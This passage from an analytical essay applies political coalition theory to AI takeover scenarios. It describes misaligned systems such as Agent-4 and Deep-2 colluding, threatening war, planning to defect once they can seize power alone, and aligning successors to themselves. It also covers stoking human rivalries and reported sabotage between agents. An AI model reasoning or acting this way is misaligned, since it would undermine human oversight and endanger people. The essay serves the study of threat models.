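The size argument fails when two systems have exactly opposite goals. If one gives every outcome a score of *U* and the other gives it −*U*, a successor that weights their scores by *w* and 1 − *w* scores each outcome at (2*w* − 1)*U*. With equal weights the score is always zero, so the successor ranks all outcomes equally. With unequal weights it pursues the goals of the system with the larger weight. Most disagreements are not this extreme, and the size argument should work better the more room there is for each side to get what it cares about most.

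The bargain in *AI 2027* therefore works only if the systems can share the prize and enforce the deal. The record from 2025 and 2026 offers little evidence that AI systems can do either. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were working on the same task, so they had nothing to compromise over, and the Claude agents with conflicting objectives turned to sabotage. They may not have been capable enough to reach and enforce a bargain the way the story's superintelligences do.

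### When there is no next election

A party that loses an election can bargain over the next government. In Riker's theory, this keeps the winners under pressure, because the losers are always available as partners who would accept a smaller share. If one side takes over the world permanently, the losers may not be there to make another offer.

A safe majority is more valuable when the winners also take what the losers already have. Suppose a coalition of 52 equal members has an 80% chance of winning a prize of 100 units, and a coalition of 60 has a 90% chance. Each member's share of a win would be 1.92 units in the smaller coalition and 1.67 in the larger. Allowing for the risk of defeat, membership is worth 1.54 units in the smaller coalition and 1.50 in the larger. If each member also loses one unit in a defeat, those values fall to 1.34 and 1.40, so the larger coalition is worth more.

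How much margin a system wants also depends on whether waiting helps it. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 has no rival, so it delays its attack until victory is almost certain. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, here called Deep-2, put their chance of taking over at only 10%, but they expect Elara-3, a loyal American system, to overtake them soon. They have little to gain by waiting, so they are willing to threaten a war they would probably lose.

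Deep-2 and Agent-4 also gain from the threat of war. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The split between Deep-2 and Agent-4 roughly follows their power, but the split between the pair and the Americans does not, because Elara-3 cares about the people a war would kill. The calculation for the five arenas assumed that partners share by size. If fear of war affects the shares this much, a large partner with a lot to lose may accept a smaller share than a small one with nothing to lose.

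#### Keeping the winners together

Partners in a final takeover must also worry about each other defecting. In the scenario, the best policy for each of the two misaligned systems is to cooperate while that helps and defect once it can seize power alone. At first they need each other too much to defect. Their later deal with Elara-3 relies on a new Consensus-1, which runs on most of the world's AI chips and enforces the terms on everyone.

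*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes bargaining problems between AIs and humans that could also arise between two AIs, for instance if one improved much faster than the other. If the two also misjudged each other's strength, they would have Riker's usual reason to recruit more allies than they need.

If nobody can enforce a deal, weaker systems should refuse to join a coalition that might turn on them later, as in the example of the three people with guns. But if an enforcer like Consensus-1 works, the winners can never expel anyone and the first bargain is permanent, so the pressure towards a minimum winning coalition would operate only while the systems were choosing their partners. Both scenarios end with the same device, but this is not independent support for it, because the second scenario's ending came from *AI 2027* after two other attempted endings ran into problems.

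### Loyalties that training has fixed

The size argument assumes that people choose which of their identities to act on, but training may have already settled this for an AI system. Safer-4 sides with its American overseers for reasons other than the size of their group, and it would presumably stay with them if they were losing. In that case, group sizes would help predict which groups could win, but not which one an AI system would join.

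AI systems and company executives, as well as developers, could determine what a system is loyal to. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 tries to align its successor to itself instead of to the company's rules, so a goal could pass from one system to the next without any human intending it. The story also raises the possibility that a few executives could secretly train the company's systems to obey them. Those systems would share the category "loyal to the executives", and outsiders could not see which systems belonged to it.

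A system with a fixed goal can still change allies. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4's goals stay the same throughout, but it works first with a rival country's AI, then with a dozen governments, and finally makes a deal with Elara-3, whose evidence had helped to get it shut down. Such a system joins groups only as a means to its goal, so the size argument may apply to it better than to a villager who feels attached to his tribe. The argument applies poorly to a system whose goal is the welfare of one particular group. An analyst would need to know, for each system, whether training had given it a goal it could pursue with changing allies or a loyalty to one group.

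Recent experiments suggest that developers and operators can change what models favour fairly easily. Fine-tuning models on a description of the self changed what they tried to protect, and a name in the prompt switched a trained preference on or off. A preference that changes with the prompt is hardly fixed, but the model hasn't chosen it for advantage. For present systems, the interests of whoever writes the prompt may be a better guide than group size to which line they would organise along.

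### Who would do the mobilising

A category of the right size has no effect until somebody appeals to it. Politicians in Zambia and Malawi did this because they wanted office, but it isn't clear who would do it for AI systems. In Chen's test with a richer group, some agents joined that group only when invited, so it may matter a great deal who sends the invitations.

Firms and governments are the obvious candidates for AI systems to organise around, since they already decide which systems run and for whom. This supports the view that conflicts would more likely have humans and AIs on both sides than set all humans against a united front of AIs. Humans have always had enemies among themselves, and on this view AIs would too. Its defenders say that wars start when institutions for keeping the peace break down, and that agents with different values can live under the same laws. A company whose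 AI tried to seize power would face every other AI company and every government with its own AI, and most of these benefit from laws that protect property.

This position assumes that no single group of AIs could win everything, that AIs would still need human partners or institutions, and that existing quarrels would keep humans from uniting first. It is consistent with small biases towards a system's own developer, like those that Betley and colleagues found in Claude, and with the sabotage between copies with conflicting objectives. But these systems work for people because people run them, so this is weak evidence.

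The 2026 scenario shows how mixed groups might form and why they might not last. Agent-4 tells foreign leaders that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. The United States responds with sanctions and offers to share 15% of its AI compute among governments that agree to inspections. The world divides into Agent-4's hosts and America's partners, with humans and AIs in both camps. But the AIs make the final bargain with each other, only the American leadership is fully informed, and the governments that trusted Agent-4 and Deep-2 get no share of space. The line that people campaign on can therefore be quite different from the one that determines who gets the prize.

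Humans could also unintentionally make being an AI a salient identity. *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* discusses Hanson's complaint that people who worry about AI fear future AIs far more than future humans, and treat the AIs as outsiders. People with this worry can answer that AIs may be more likely to kill everyone. Still, a policy that treated all AI systems as one enemy would give systems with nothing else in common a reason to cooperate, much as small African groups seem to organise when a large one mobilises against them.

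Some people and systems also have an interest in preventing such a line from forming. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, use a game-theoretic model to study quarrels between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its future ones. They argue that groups under a common threat gain by uniting against it, and that the threat gains by dividing them. A misaligned system would therefore have good reason to encourage national rivalries among humans, as Agent-4 does. Humans use the same tactic against AIs when they reward one for reporting on another.
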